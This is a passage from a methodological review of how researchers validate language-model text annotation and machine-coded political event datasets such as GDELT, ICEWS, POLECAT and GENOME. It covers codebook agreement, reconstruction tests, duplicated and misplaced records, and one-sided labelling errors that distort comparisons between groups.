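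The credit-claiming codebook shows how much a written document can leave out. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Like the independent coders, a model has only the written codebook to work from.

Nakamura and colleagues compared 14 studies, including several tasks with low human agreement, and rewrote one vague codebook to see how much the wording mattered. Coders had to decide whether a passage of advice to American leaders during Cold War crises concerned an adversary's politics rather than military matters. The new codebook had clearer definitions, guidance for passages that mix the two, and four example passages. Alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the human coders, and several reached 0.54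 to 0.64. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B agreed less, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions.

The people and the models relabeled the same 100 texts, so the experiment did not test the codebook on new ones. One of the three coders had written the revision and knew what it was meant to say. A rule can also raise agreement by replacing a difficult concept with a narrower one that is easier to code. Under the new codebook, though, the three coders differed from the original study's labels about as often as from one another, which is some evidence that this didn't happen here.

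### Rebuilding the text from the label

Audits of this kind usually need some human labels. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a test that works without them, based on the idea that a good label should help a model reconstruct the text.

The researcher asks a model to label a passage, for example as "negative" in tone. The model then writes many new passages with that label, following a prompt that also describes the original's topic, length and style. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cosine similarity measures how close two lists are. The test statistic is the average similarity between the original and the new passages:

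τ = (1/N) × Σ similarity(original, new passage i)

To choose τ, the researcher treats one of the generated passages as the original, calculates its average similarity to the others, and repeats this many times. The researcher then sets τ to the 5th percentile of these averages. The label fails if the real passage's average similarity to the generated ones is below τ.

One objection is that the test is circular, since the same model writes the passages and labels them. Hansen adds two safeguards. The model must recover the intended label for at least 90% of the passages it generated, and passages written for different labels must be distinguishable. The second safeguard should catch a model that writes cheerful passages whatever label it receives.

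Claude 4.5 Sonnet labeled a passage on risk from a bank's annual report "negative" and recovered that label from all 100 passages it had written with it. The label narrowly passed, with a similarity of 0.623 against a threshold of 0.620. All five of Hansen's example passages passed on a three-step sentiment scale. On a five-step scale, two failed because the model recovered "mostly negative" from only 5% to 7% of the passages it had written with that label. Labels for whether a text was clear or vague failed for three of the five. The test also rejected a label that wrongly described the bank passage as discussing investments. Smaller and older models failed more often.

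The second safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Hansen describes setting the threshold by generating new passages for the same two labels and repeating the comparison, so a pair of labels should pass about 95% of the time however alike their passages are. On the five-step scale, "negative" and "mostly negative" passages about the bank had an average similarity of 0.639, and the pair passed even though this was higher than the 0.620 between the original and the "negative" passages. A stricter rule would require passages with different labels to be clearly less alike than passages with the same label.

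Hansen acknowledges one error that the test can't catch. If a model calls positive texts negative and negative texts positive, and makes the same reversal when it writes, the reconstructed text will match the original and the label will pass. Hansen thinks this very unlikely, which is fair for a word like "negative". But a wrong label can also pass if the model misunderstands it consistently. A model that counts supportive rallies as protests will label a rally "protest", write about more rallies when asked for protests on the same topic, and then recognize them as protests. Researchers with a special definition most need to find this error.

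A larger trial on sentences from financial news leaves the same doubt. Hansen compared the test with labels from people who had judged how each sentence would affect a share price. Of the sentences on which everyone agreed, 82% passed the test and 92% matched the human label. Of those with the least agreement, 68% passed and 65% matched. In every disagreement between the model and the people, the people had chosen "neutral", and the model had usually labelled the sentence "positive". About half of these "positive" labels passed the test. Hansen suggests that the model detected financial significance that the people missed, but a model that reads too much good news into neutral sentences would produce the same result.

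The test also can't cover content that models refuse to write, such as hate speech.

### Correct labels for the wrong reasons

The tests above show which parts of the prompt affect the label. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that validation should also show that the model checked each thing the concept requires. A model may instead rely on surface features, such as particular words, that usually accompany the concept. Human coders can do the same. Pita cites a study of speed-dating transcripts in which ChatGPT's ratings correlated more strongly with human ratings (0.21 to 0.35) than either did with whether the daters exchanged contact details (about 0.12). Both ChatGPT and the human raters took negative wording as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

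Pita's remedy is to split a concept into yes-or-no questions. In one theory of moral judgment, a text expresses "care" if it presents someone as suffering, treats that suffering as morally important, and takes a stance on it. The model answers each question separately and quotes the words that support its answer. A published formula combines the answers, so the researcher can see whether it puts nearly all its weight on the first question, in which case a clinical report of an injury would count as care.

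Even if a model's labels are accurate, how it arrived at them matters when the texts change. A shortcut that works on one newspaper or decade may fail on another, and the researcher won't have expert labels for every new source.

Pita's method doesn't fully solve the problem, and Pita concedes that a visible path can still be the wrong one. The researcher fits the formula to human labels, so the formula can reproduce the coders' mistakes. Halterman and Keith warn that a model's explanations don't always reflect how it reached its answer, and the same may be true of the words it quotes. Pita has not yet demonstrated the method from start to finish.

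### What a passed audit shows

A model that passes the order, placeholder and swap tests is using the written definitions, so its labels should change if someone rewrites them. This matters to researchers who want to compare two definitions of protest or apply a new one. The definitions may still be poor, because a model can faithfully follow an incomplete codebook, as in Halterman and Keith's simulations.

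Passing is also weak evidence that a model labels difficult texts correctly. Swapping two category names doesn't move the boundary between the categories, so a model can follow the swap and still misjudge whether a scuffle at a barricade is a riot. It can also make most of its errors in the same direction.

Failing the swap test doesn't prove that a model's ordinary labels are wrong, because the names and definitions in an ordinary codebook usually lead to the same label. The risk of error is greatest where they differ, and a researcher can test those cases directly. For the CAMEO definition, the researcher could collect perhaps 50 reports of rallies in support of a policy and count how many the model labels as protests. If it labels 45 of them that way, it is not applying the exclusion, and the archive's protest count will be too high by roughly nine for every ten such rallies.

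## The record of machine-coded event data

Political scientists have used computers to code news reports since the early 1990s, about thirty years before they began to use language models. The resulting event data are structured records of who did what to whom, when and where, which researchers count to follow conflicts, forecast crises and test theories about protest. The developers of the early programs validated them much as researchers now validate language models, by comparing their labels with those of human coders, and the programs did well. Researchers later compared the finished datasets with other records of the same events and found large errors that the earlier tests had missed.

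### From hand coding to dictionaries

In the 1960s and 1970s, students read newspapers and sorted the events in them into categories. Two collections made this way, Charles McClelland's World Event Interaction Survey (WEIS) and Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank, became common sources for research on international relations. The work was slow and tedious, and researchers used the collections less as they went out of date.

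Philip Schrodt, Deborah Gerner and their colleagues at the University of Kansas replaced student coders with a program, the Kansas Event Data System (KEDS). It read the opening sentences of Reuters reports and looked up their words in dictionaries. One early KEDS dataset held about 60,000 events over 12 years among Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon, the Palestinians and Syria. With suitable dictionaries, a single researcher could do in days or weeks what had taken months. Schrodt later wrote an open-source successor, TABARI, and he and Gerner helped devise the CAMEO coding scheme, which has 20 main event categories and more than 250 detailed ones. By the mid-2000s, nearly every political science article that used event data used machine-coded data.

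Two much larger datasets followed. The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) began as a project of the US defense research agency DARPA, and Lockheed Martin maintained it. Kalev Leetaru launched the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT) in 2013. GDELT uses TABARI and CAMEO and covers news from 1979 onward. It draws on tens of thousands of news sites and publishes new records every 15 minutes.

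### One sentence through a dictionary coder

Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) illustrate the method with the sentence "Secretary of State John Kerry complained about Russia's support of Syria's Bashar al-Assad". A dictionary coder first looks for names on its list of actors and finds Kerry, whom the list assigns to the US government, and Russia. It then looks for the verb on a second list, which puts "complained about" in the CAMEO category DISAPPROVE. It codes the actor before the verb as the source of the action and the actor after it as the target, which gives the record US GOVERNMENT / DISAPPROVE / RUSSIAN GOVERNMENT. Researchers can then convert the category into a number on the Goldstein scale, where −10 is the most hostile kind of event.

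If the reporter had written that Kerry "attacked" Russia's support for Assad, a program whose dictionary listed "attack" only under military force would have recorded an American assault on Russia. A developer can add a pattern for that phrase, but reporters also use military words for arguments, elections and football matches, and no dictionary has a pattern for every such use.

Errors are easy to find in machine-coded event data. In June 2019, ICEWS, which by then used some machine learning, recorded 25 events in which the United States and Iran fought "with artillery and tanks" in Washington, DC. The reports described a war of words. GDELT recorded an article about the protection of cows in India as a use of conventional military force. ICEWS also placed a hijacking or abduction in Chikore, Zimbabwe, but Chikore was the surname of an airline executive, not a place.

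### Tests against human coders

Schrodt and Gerner compared machine-coded with human-coded data in 1994. They checked whether the two series rose and fell together and followed the same cycles, and found no systematic differences. But they had built the program themselves, and for almost a decade no one evaluated such a program independently of its developers.

King and Lowe published the first independent evaluation in 2003, in *An Automated Information Extraction Tool for International Conflict Data*. They tested the VRA Reader, a commercial program that assigned each event in the first sentence of a Reuters report to one of 157 types. A report that Israel had sent aid to Colombia after an earthquake killed at least 938 people should be coded as two events: one act of humanitarian aid, from Israel to Colombia, and one natural disaster, with the earthquake as the source and the victims as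 the target. King and Lowe asked the company to write down its coding rules in full so that human coders could learn the scheme from documents that anyone could obtain, without training from the company's staff.

Some event types were too rare for an ordinary random sample to be useful. Of the 45,000 events the program coded in the former Yugoslavia, 10,605 were neutral comments, 35 were threats of military attack and four were apologies. Lowe and King note in *Some statistical methods for evaluating information extraction systems* that a random sample of news leads will usually contain no events of the rarest types.

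Sampling equal numbers of events from each category a program assigned gives a good estimate of precision but can overstate recall, which King and Lowe wanted to measure. In an invented example, a program labels 10,000 events as comments and 50 as threats, and a person checks 50 of each. Of the 50 labeled threats, 40 are real. Of the 50 labeled comments, one is really a threat. The program found 40 of the 41 real threats in the sample, so recall appears to be 98%. But the person checked only 1 in 200 of the labeled comments, so the one missed threat represents about 200 in the full data. The program therefore found 40 of about 240 threats, and its recall is about 17%.

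King and Lowe sampled in this biased way and then corrected for it. The program's output shows how common each machine-assigned category is, so Bayes' theorem can turn the sample into an estimate of recall:

recall for type i = P(true i | coded i) × P(coded i) / sum over all types k of [P(true i | coded k) × P(coded k)]

In the example, the numerator corresponds to 40 threats and the denominator to 240. The correction removes the bias, but the result is still uncertain because the estimate of 200 missed threats is based on a single event. A second sample could easily give zero or 400.

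King and Lowe found that the program performed as well as trained Harvard undergraduates. They expected it to do better than people on longer jobs, because it doesn't get tired or bored. They tested only how well it coded the type of event, and assumed it had identified the actors correctly.

Human coding was also a less accurate standard than it seemed. Schrodt and Yonamine warn researchers that skeptics will point to sentences the program coded wrongly, and they reply that any event dataset contains many such errors, whether people or machines coded it. They note that several published tests found machines about as accurate as people, though people's accuracy was quite low in some of those tests.

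The developers therefore had good reasons to conclude that machines matched people. The comparisons came out even, the programs were far cheaper, and a program with the same dictionaries applied the same rules to every report. But people make many mistakes, so matching their accuracy was a modest achievement. The tests also gave coders a fixed set of texts, so they did not count it as an error if an event was missing because Reuters never reported it, or if one event was recorded four times because Reuters reported it four times.

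### Protests in Latin America

Wang and colleagues instead studied the finished datasets, comparing protest data from GDELT and ICEWS with two collections in which people did some or all of the coding. The Gold Standard Report (GSR), from the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, is a hand-coded record of events in Latin America since 2011, based on local and international news. SPEED, from the University of Illinois, combines human and automated coding and covers the whole world.

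| Datasets compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDELT and GSR | Average correlation across Latin America | 0.222 |
| ICEWS and GSR | Average correlation across Latin America | 0.229 |
| GDELT and ICEWS | Average correlation across Latin America | 0.317 |
| GDELT and SPEED | Both record a protest on the same day | 17.2% |
| ICEWS and SPEED | Both record a protest on the same day | 10.3% |

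Wang and colleagues did not expect the totals to match, because ICEWS was built to follow strategic dealings, often between states, while GSR was meant for local issues. They did expect the two datasets to rise and fall together, but the datasets mostly did not. The correlations were higher for countries that the Western press covers often, such as Brazil.

Unlike older datasets, GDELT links most of its records to the news story behind them, and Wang and colleagues used these links to check its protest records. Of 431,549 protest records up to July 2014, 344,481 had a working link. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates, stories without protest words and stories about the wrong dates, which left 113,932 events that seemed very likely to be protests. A machine-learning classifier judged only 49.5% of these to be real protests, and human coders who checked 1,000 records found a similar share.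 Wang and colleagues report that 21% of GDELT's valid links led to a true protest. Their printed counts give about 16%, so the 21% probably uses a smaller base, such as the number of distinct links.

ICEWS did much better. About 80% of its events that passed a keyword filter were protests (the closest comparable figure for GDELT is 49.5%), and fewer than 20% of its records were duplicates. But it correlated no better with GSR than GDELT did. If a dataset records only a few protests, it can misrepresent when protests happen even if most of the protests it records are real.

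Other comparisons had found much closer agreement. Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, cite a correlation of 0.84 between daily protest counts in GDELT and ICEWS for Egypt in 2011 and 2012, and a rank correlation of 0.80 between GDELT and a hand-coded collection drawn from the *New York Times*.

These results can all be right. A correlation depends on how much the true number of protests varies as well as on how large the errors are. If two datasets each equal the true count plus independent errors of the same size, then

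correlation = variance of the true count / (variance of the true count + variance of the errors)

If each dataset's errors have a variance of 3, the correlation between the two is 1/4, or 0.25, in a quiet country where the true count has a variance of 1. In an upheaval that raises the variance of the true count to 15, the correlation is 15/18, or 0.83, although neither dataset has become more accurate. Egypt went through such an upheaval during its revolution. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in Venezuela, where both GDELT and ICEWS registered the surge in protests of early 2014. Correlations also rose when they used weekly or monthly totals, which average out some of the errors.

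### Protests in Europe

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted a list of the largest protests in Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom from 2015 to 2020. GDELT listed 379,747 protest events for these countries. Four coders read the stories behind a random sample of 1,000 events, using an internet archive and translation software where necessary, and could confirm 448 of them.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tried to train a classifier to remove the false records. GDELT's own variables, such as the tone of the coverage and the number of articles, weren't enough to tell real events from false ones, so they downloaded the stories, translated the foreign ones and counted protest words in them. With this information the classifier reached a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.83 on test events.

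They applied it to widely reported events and kept 6,190 that it had marked as protests, each with at least eleven articles. Three people checked every one and confirmed 3,564, or 58% (the paper reports 58.5%, but its counts give 57.6%). That is well below the precision of 0.74 on the test events. Even wide coverage did not guarantee that a protest had taken place where GDELT put it.

Many of the false records had nothing to do with protest, and others assigned real protests to the wrong country. GDELT often labeled protests in Hong Kong, a former British territory, as events in the United Kingdom. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that wrong labels also hide protests, because a German protest that GDELT places elsewhere does not appear in a search for events in Germany. They could not count these missed protests without redoing GDELT's work from the beginning.

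### Repeated reports and wrong places

Errors that would be harmless in a single record can create a false trend when they accumulate. In 2014, after the kidnapping of schoolgirls from Chibok in Nigeria, the news site FiveThirtyEight reported, based on GDELT data, that kidnappings in the country were rising steeply. It soon apologized. The world's press had reported the Chibok kidnapping repeatedly, with conflicting details, and GDELT had counted the coverage as hundreds of additional kidnappings. When a story gave the location only as "Nigeria", GDELT placed the event at the center of the country, so the region around the capital appeared to have an unusually high kidnapping rate.

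GDELT checks for repeated reports only within the 15 minutes in which an event first appears. ICEWS generally drops repeated stories that have the same publisher, headline and date, but keeps the same story from different publishers. Newspapers publish the most follow-up reports on the deadliest events, to update the number of victims. Duplicates therefore inflate the counts of large attacks more than those of small ones, which is a differential error in any comparison of the two.

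In 2014, Hammond and Weidmann compared GDELT with two hand-coded datasets, ACLED and Uppsala University's Georeferenced Event Dataset (GED). They found a modest match, and GDELT was less accurate for events far from major cities, where fewer journalists go.

ICEWS did better in Colombia, where the research center CINEP has kept an independent record of the conflict for over 40 years, using national and regional newspapers, victims' testimony, and reports from government and other organizations. The record covers which of Colombia's 1,116 municipalities suffered violence against civilians by the FARC rebels between 2002 and 2009. ICEWS agreed with CINEP on 73.4% of municipalities, and GED agreed with CINEP on 78.5%. Cohen's kappa was between 0.20 and 0.40 for both. Both datasets missed attacks, especially in the west and south. The misses were related to a municipality's population and how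 rugged its terrain was, but not to its distance from Bogotá.

ICEWS and GED were both slightly more accurate in five remote municipalities than in five near the capital, although ten municipalities are too few to show a real difference. ICEWS gave less precise locations than GED, but it made up for this by missing fewer attacks, because it drew on more news sources.

The Colombian comparison is good evidence that machine-coded data can be about as valid as hand-coded data. It is also a lenient test, because it records only whether a municipality had at least one attack in the period. ICEWS could have listed the same attack ten times without lowering its agreement with CINEP. The hand-coded data, GED, were only in fair agreement with CINEP, so ICEWS could match them and still contain many errors.

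### Definitions and sources

Hand-coded datasets can also differ enormously, so human coding doesn't establish which record is correct. ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths from political violence in Mexico in 2021, while GED recorded 28. For the Philippines in 2020, ACLED recorded 901 and GED 37.

Most of this gap comes from the codebooks. GED includes an event only if someone died in it and it belongs to a conflict between identified parties that killed at least 25 people in a year. Gangs that kill for Mexican cartels often have no public name, and the vigilantes who killed drug suspects in the Philippines were not fighting for control of the government. ACLED counts both kinds of violence. Its researchers, who have an obvious stake in the comparison, argue that a definition based on older civil wars misses such violence. A scholar of civil war may still prefer GED's narrower count, which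 is easier to apply consistently across countries. Neither project has mislabeled the killings, so a better coder applying the same rules to the same reports would not change either total.

The choice of sources matters as much. Nearly 60% of GED's sources are newswires that compile reports in English. ACLED draws 58% of its single-source events from reports in other languages, and 69% of its events in Somalia from one network of local sources. A coder that reads only English newswires can't record most of these events, however accurately it codes. Reports of conflict in the English-language press also drop in December, when many foreign correspondents are on leave, so a dataset built on them shows a seasonal lull in conflict that may not exist.

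### Why tests on sentences missed these errors

A coder can score well on sentences and still produce a poor dataset. In a hypothetical country with 100 protests in a year, newspapers report 50 of them in five articles each, so the archive contains 250 articles about protests and 10,000 about other things. The coder recognizes 95% of the protest articles and wrongly flags 2% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of article, it would be 96.5% accurate, and a trained student might do no better.

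For 100 protests, the dataset would contain about 238 correct records and 200 false ones, so only 54% of the 438 records would describe a protest. The correct records would be repeated reports of 50 protests, and the 50 that no newspaper covered would be missing. If half of the articles named only the country, the coder could also place many of the correct records in the wrong province, and a test of event types would not count this as an error.

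Each of these faults needs its own check. Researchers can find false records by reading the stories behind a random sample of the output, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. Finding duplicates requires comparing records with one another. Finding missing events requires a separate record, such as CINEP's archive, and even that is incomplete. GSR and SPEED also rely on the news, so they can reveal reported protests that are missing from ICEWS, but not protests that went unreported.

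### When trends hold although counts are wrong

Defenders of machine-coded data reply that many studies don't need exact counts. A researcher who wants to know whether protests rose after an election needs only an error rate that stays the same over time. If 45% of a dataset's protest records are real both before and after the election, and real records rise from 1,000 to 1,200, the total rises from about 2,222 to about 2,667, which is also a 20% increase.

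Some evidence supports this defense. In Colombia, statistical models of FARC violence gave similar results with machine-coded and hand-coded data, and predicted CINEP's record about equally well with either. Wang and colleagues' higher correlations for monthly totals also support it. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that GDELT's false records follow no pattern, which would make comparisons over time and between places reliable even though the records are not valid.

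That last inference is weak because it rests on classifiers that couldn't separate true from false events using GDELT's variables. A classifier trained on at most 1,000 events can miss an important pattern in the errors, and the study's own results contain one. GDELT recorded some of the 2019 Hong Kong protests as British, so Britain's protest count could rise in a year when nothing had changed in Britain.

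For the error to stay stable, the sources must also stay stable. GDELT has added sources over the years, and Wang and colleagues complain that the project has not been fully open about how, which makes a spike hard to interpret. If new sources lower the share of real records from 45% to 40% in the example above, the total rises by 35% instead of 20%. Dividing protest records by all records corrects for general growth in news, but not for a change in the kind of news. ICEWS has kept a more consistent set of sources for nearly 25 years, so its trends are more trustworthy.

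Users often skip these questions. In 2020 *The Economist* reported that political protests had become more widespread and more frequent, based on a think tank's analysis of GDELT. The claim may be correct, but to support it, someone would have to show that the share of real protests among GDELT's records stayed about the same over the period. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, even academic articles that mention GDELT's false records often use the data unfiltered.

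### From POLECAT to language models

Andrew Halterman, Schrodt and others developed POLECAT, the successor to ICEWS. According to Parus Analytics' *Automated Coding Papers*, POLECAT's coder replaces the large, hard-to-update dictionaries with neural networks trained on expert annotations, and uses Wikipedia to identify actors. It codes news in several languages using PLOVER, a simpler scheme than CAMEO.

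Many records in the POLECAT event dataset are incomplete. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) began with 2.23 million POLECAT records from January 2018 to July 2024 and removed those with no actor, or with one actor and no recipient, which left about 556,000. Some of the removed records may not be missing anything, since a march need not have a named target, but three quarters of the records can't be used to study who did what to whom. POLECAT stopped receiving updates in 2024, so a researcher who needs a series up to the present has to join it to a dataset with a different coder, and the change of coder could cause a jump where the two meet.

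Language models could remove some of the old faults because they read for meaning instead of matching words. A current model is unlikely to mistake a war of words for an artillery battle. Earlier coding programs processed one sentence at a time. Wang and colleagues blamed this for many duplicates, since a single sentence often doesn't show that an event is old. *Lemonade* (2025) tests language models on whole documents in 20 languages, using events from ACLED that the researchers partly relabeled. Models also need clear rules, but He and colleagues' codebook tests on PLOVER suggest that small models don't follow them reliably.

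### Battles and attacks on civilians in West Africa

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested whether language models make one-sided errors when they code conflict. They gave six models 1,000 ACLED event descriptions from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, half about state forces and half about other groups, and had them choose among ACLED's six event types. Four of the models were general-purpose, with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Muki and Owolabi had fine-tuned the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, on 81,104 ACLED events from Africa. The most sensitive distinction is between a battle, in which armed groups fight each other, and violence against civilians.

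| Model | Accuracy, Nigeria | Accuracy, Cameroon | Cameroon battles labeled as attacks on civilians (of 339) | Cameroon attacks on civilians labeled as battles (of 362) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4% | 61.8% | 62 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.5% | 68.8% | 35 | 0 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 76.0% | 66.2% | 14 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | 69.9% | 16 | 6 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97.2% | 94.3% | 2 | 1 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97.0% | 96.4% | 1 | 3 |

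Gemma labeled 18% of the battles in Cameroon as attacks on civilians and never made the opposite mistake. If it made no other errors, it would report 424 attacks instead of 362, or 17% too many. Labeled examples in the prompt did not reliably reduce this imbalance. Olmo's rate of false attacks exceeded its rate of false battles by 1.6 percentage points with three examples and by 10.4 points with five, but Llama's gap nearly disappeared with five.

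The models' errors also differed between state forces and other groups. In Nigeria, Mistral's recall for violence against civilians was 22.5 points lower when state forces were responsible than when another group was. Llama's false positive rate for violence against civilians was 17.7 points higher for groups outside the state than for state forces. A dataset made with either model would understate the share of violence that the state commits. In Cameroon, however, Olmo was better at recognizing attacks by state forces than attacks by others.

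Muki and Owolabi say that even their fine-tuned models are biased toward the state, because in Nigeria these models assigned the label "violence against civilians" about 31 percentage points less often to events with state actors. This gap is weaker evidence of model bias than it looks, because the models matched ACLED on 97% of events. That leaves about 30 errors in 1,000 events, which can account for at most six points of the gap when each group has 500 events. The rest must already be in ACLED's labels, and the experiment can't show whether state forces in the sample attacked civilians less often or ACLED's coders or sources favor the state.

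Wording also affected the labels. When Muki and Owolabi inserted the word "unprovoked" into the Nigerian descriptions, the label changed in 21% of 114 trials, against 4% for neutral edits. Some of these label changes may be sensible, since an unprovoked attack is harder to read as a battle. In Cameroon, the phrase "violating human rights" changed the label in four of only six trials. Such edits had little effect on the fine-tuned models' labels.

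All of the models were small, and the best current models would probably make fewer mistakes. The test is also the same kind as those of the 1990s. ACLED's staff had already chosen the sources, merged duplicate reports, determined the location and written a short description of each event. The fine-tuned models' high accuracy therefore applies only to the last step of the process, and those models had been trained on descriptions in the same style.

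### GENOME and the choice of sources

Dell'Orto and Kommandeur (2026), of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, built the *GENOME* dataset partly to fill the gap that POLECAT left. They used language models for nearly the whole process. A model reads a newswire article, summarizes its main event, names the actors and recipients, and chooses one of PLOVER's 16 event types. It can also name a third party, which older schemes could not record.

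Two features address the old problems of misdated and duplicated events. The model infers the date on which the event took place, so an article about the anniversary of a massacre need not be recorded as a new massacre. A separate step merges repeated reports. According to the documentation of HCSS Data Lab's *GENOME*, this step scores pairs of events on how similar their summaries are in meaning, how far their actors and locations overlap, and whether they have the same type. It links pairs above a threshold and merges every group of linked events into one. This can merge distinct events. If Monday's march resembles Tuesday's and Tuesday's resembles Wednesday's, all three become a single event, even if Monday's and Wednesday's have little in common. The developers acknowledge that the results depend on the threshold.

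Dell'Orto and Kommandeur compared GENOME with POLECAT for February to June 2024, when both were available. The datasets agreed closely on conflict, but GENOME had many more events of cooperation, especially low-level diplomacy. The comparison is useful for continuing a POLECAT series, but it doesn't show which dataset is right. POLECAT may have missed these additional events, or the model may label routine statements as cooperation too often. Only comparison with a set of articles coded by experts could show which, and GENOME has no such set, although Wang and colleagues called for shared, hand-coded test collections in 2016.

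Other faults remain because they come from the news. GENOME draws on one commercial newswire in English, and its documentation lists a bias toward English-language and Western reporting among its limitations. Using a single source avoids the sudden growth that makes GDELT hard to interpret, but GENOME will miss events that the newswire ignores. The model also records only one main event per article, so a report on Israeli aid after an earthquake would yield either the aid or the earthquake. The newswire's provider forbids sharing the articles, so other researchers can see only short quotations and need their own access to the newswire to verify a record. The language models are closed, so their provider could withdraw them.

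A language model can even choose the sources itself. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to find, verify and code important events between pairs of countries from 1960 to 2024. The researchers argue that sanctions, treaties and military actions leave enough traces in archives and scholarship for a model trained on such material to retrieve them. That is plausible for the Cuban missile crisis but less so for a border clash between two small states in 1974. If such a clash is missing from GDELT or ICEWS, a researcher can check whether any of the sources covered it. When the model selects the events, there is no fixed list of articles to check, and a later model given the same request could return different events.

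## One-sided errors and their effect on research findings

As with machine-coded protest data, an inflated count can still allow a valid comparison between two years if the rate of overcounting stays the same. Much research makes similar comparisons, such as between two parties' speeches or between the months before and after a law. Whether label errors are equally common in both groups can matter more to these findings than the total number of errors.

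### How errors change a difference

When a label has only two values, errors can't average out the way noise in a thermometer reading does. A coder can miss a real protest but can't overcount it, and can wrongly flag another article but can't undercount it. Suppose a model finds a share r of the real protests (its recall) and wrongly flags a share f of the other articles. If the true share of protests is p, then

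measured share = f + (r − f) × p

When r and f are the same in two groups, the false flags cancel out of the comparison:

measured difference = (r − f) × true difference

With r at 0.9 and f at 0.1, a real gap of 10 percentage points appears as 8 points. The gap shrinks but keeps its direction as long as the model does better than guessing. Researchers who use such labels will miss some real differences but will seldom find false ones.

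Differential error removes this protection. Suppose the model still wrongly flags 10% of non-protest articles everywhere, but finds 90% of the protests in the capital's newspapers and only 60% of those in the provincial press.

| | True share, capital | True share, provinces | Measured share, capital | Measured share, provinces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of 0.9 in both: gap shrinks | 20% | 30% | 26% | 34% |
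| Lower recall in provinces: gap appears | 20% | 20% | 26% | 20% |
| Lower recall in provinces: gap vanishes | 20% | 32% | 26% | 26% |
| Lower recall in provinces: gap reverses | 20% | 26% | 26% | 23% |

In the last row, the model labels 86% of the articles correctly if half come from each group, but the researcher would still report that the wrong group has more protest coverage.

A more accurate model can bias a comparison more than a less accurate one if its errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose a study compares equal numbers of articles from the capital and the provinces, and 20% of the articles in each group are about protests. If a model mislabels 10% of protest articles and 10% of other articles in both groups, its labels will correctly show no difference. A model whose only mistake is missing 30% of provincial protest articles mislabels just 3% of all articles, but its labels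 give a protest share of 20% for the capital and 14% for the provinces. That false gap is about 3.6 standard errors from zero with 1,000 articles per group and about 11 with 10,000, so adding articles makes the wrong result look more certain.

### Audits for one-sided errors

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for errors of this kind in labels that carry social disapproval. The study borrows the idea of social-desirability bias from survey research, where it means giving the answer that seems more acceptable. Three open-weight models, each with 7 billion parameters, labeled tweets for six tasks under four versions of the prompt. The table gives results for the plain prompt.

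| | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets missed | 31.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Other tweets labeled hateful | 23.9% | 60.4% | 53.3% |
| Estimated share of hate speech (reference 43.0%) | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Offensive tweets missed | 72.9% | 31.2% | 26.3% |
| Other tweets labeled offensive | 3.1% | 16.5% | 18.1% |
| Estimated share of tweets against abortion (reference 67.5%) | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

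Zephyr rarely labeled a tweet offensive, while Mistral and Qwen labeled more than half of the harmless tweets hateful. A project that switched from Zephyr to Mistral halfway through would measure a rise in hate speech from 43% to 75% without any change in what people wrote. On abortion, all three models erred in the same direction, labeling tweets that opposed it as having no stance.

Zephyr's estimate of hate speech is exactly right because its false positives and false negatives happened to cancel in this mix of tweets. If only 10% of the tweets were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, its estimate would be about 28%. Even when the total is correct, the errors weaken comparisons. By the formula above, a real difference between two groups of users would shrink to 45% of its size, and a researcher would need about five times as many tweets to detect it.

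Rewording the prompt did not solve the problem. Telling the models that they were committed to safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%. Asking them to reason briefly before answering raised it to 53.9%, well short of 67.5%. The same request made Zephyr miss fewer hateful tweets but raised its estimate of hate speech from correct to four points too high.

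These figures come from three small models, one platform and, for political stance, 280 tweets on one subject. The models differ in their data and in several stages of training, so Kotte doesn't claim that training them to be polite caused the pattern. Kotte also measured only totals, so the audit shows how far off a prevalence estimate can be but not whether the errors would reverse a comparison between groups of authors.

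In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis Can Introduce Serious Bias* (2025), Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao examined open-ended interviews with refugees and members of their host communities. They warn that a model's errors may be related to the characteristics of the person interviewed. If a model recognizes a theme more easily in the hosts' answers than in the refugees', the measured difference between the two groups will partly reflect the model's errors.

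Sometimes the texts themselves cause one-sided errors. According to a paper in AJPS, language models placed party manifestos close to where expert surveys put them on most policy dimensions, but the two diverged on issues such as decentralisation, where parties avoid stating unpopular positions. The researchers regard this as a finding about party strategy, which is reasonable if the scores are meant to measure what a party says. If they are meant to measure what the party wants, they contain a differential error, because parties with unpopular views will look more moderate than they are.

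### Wrong conclusions in 37 annotation tasks

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often label errors change a study's conclusions. The study used 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets, including tweets, news articles, survey answers and party manifestos. Eighteen models, ranging from one with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o, labeled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. Most of the prompts came from earlier work or the original coding guidelines.

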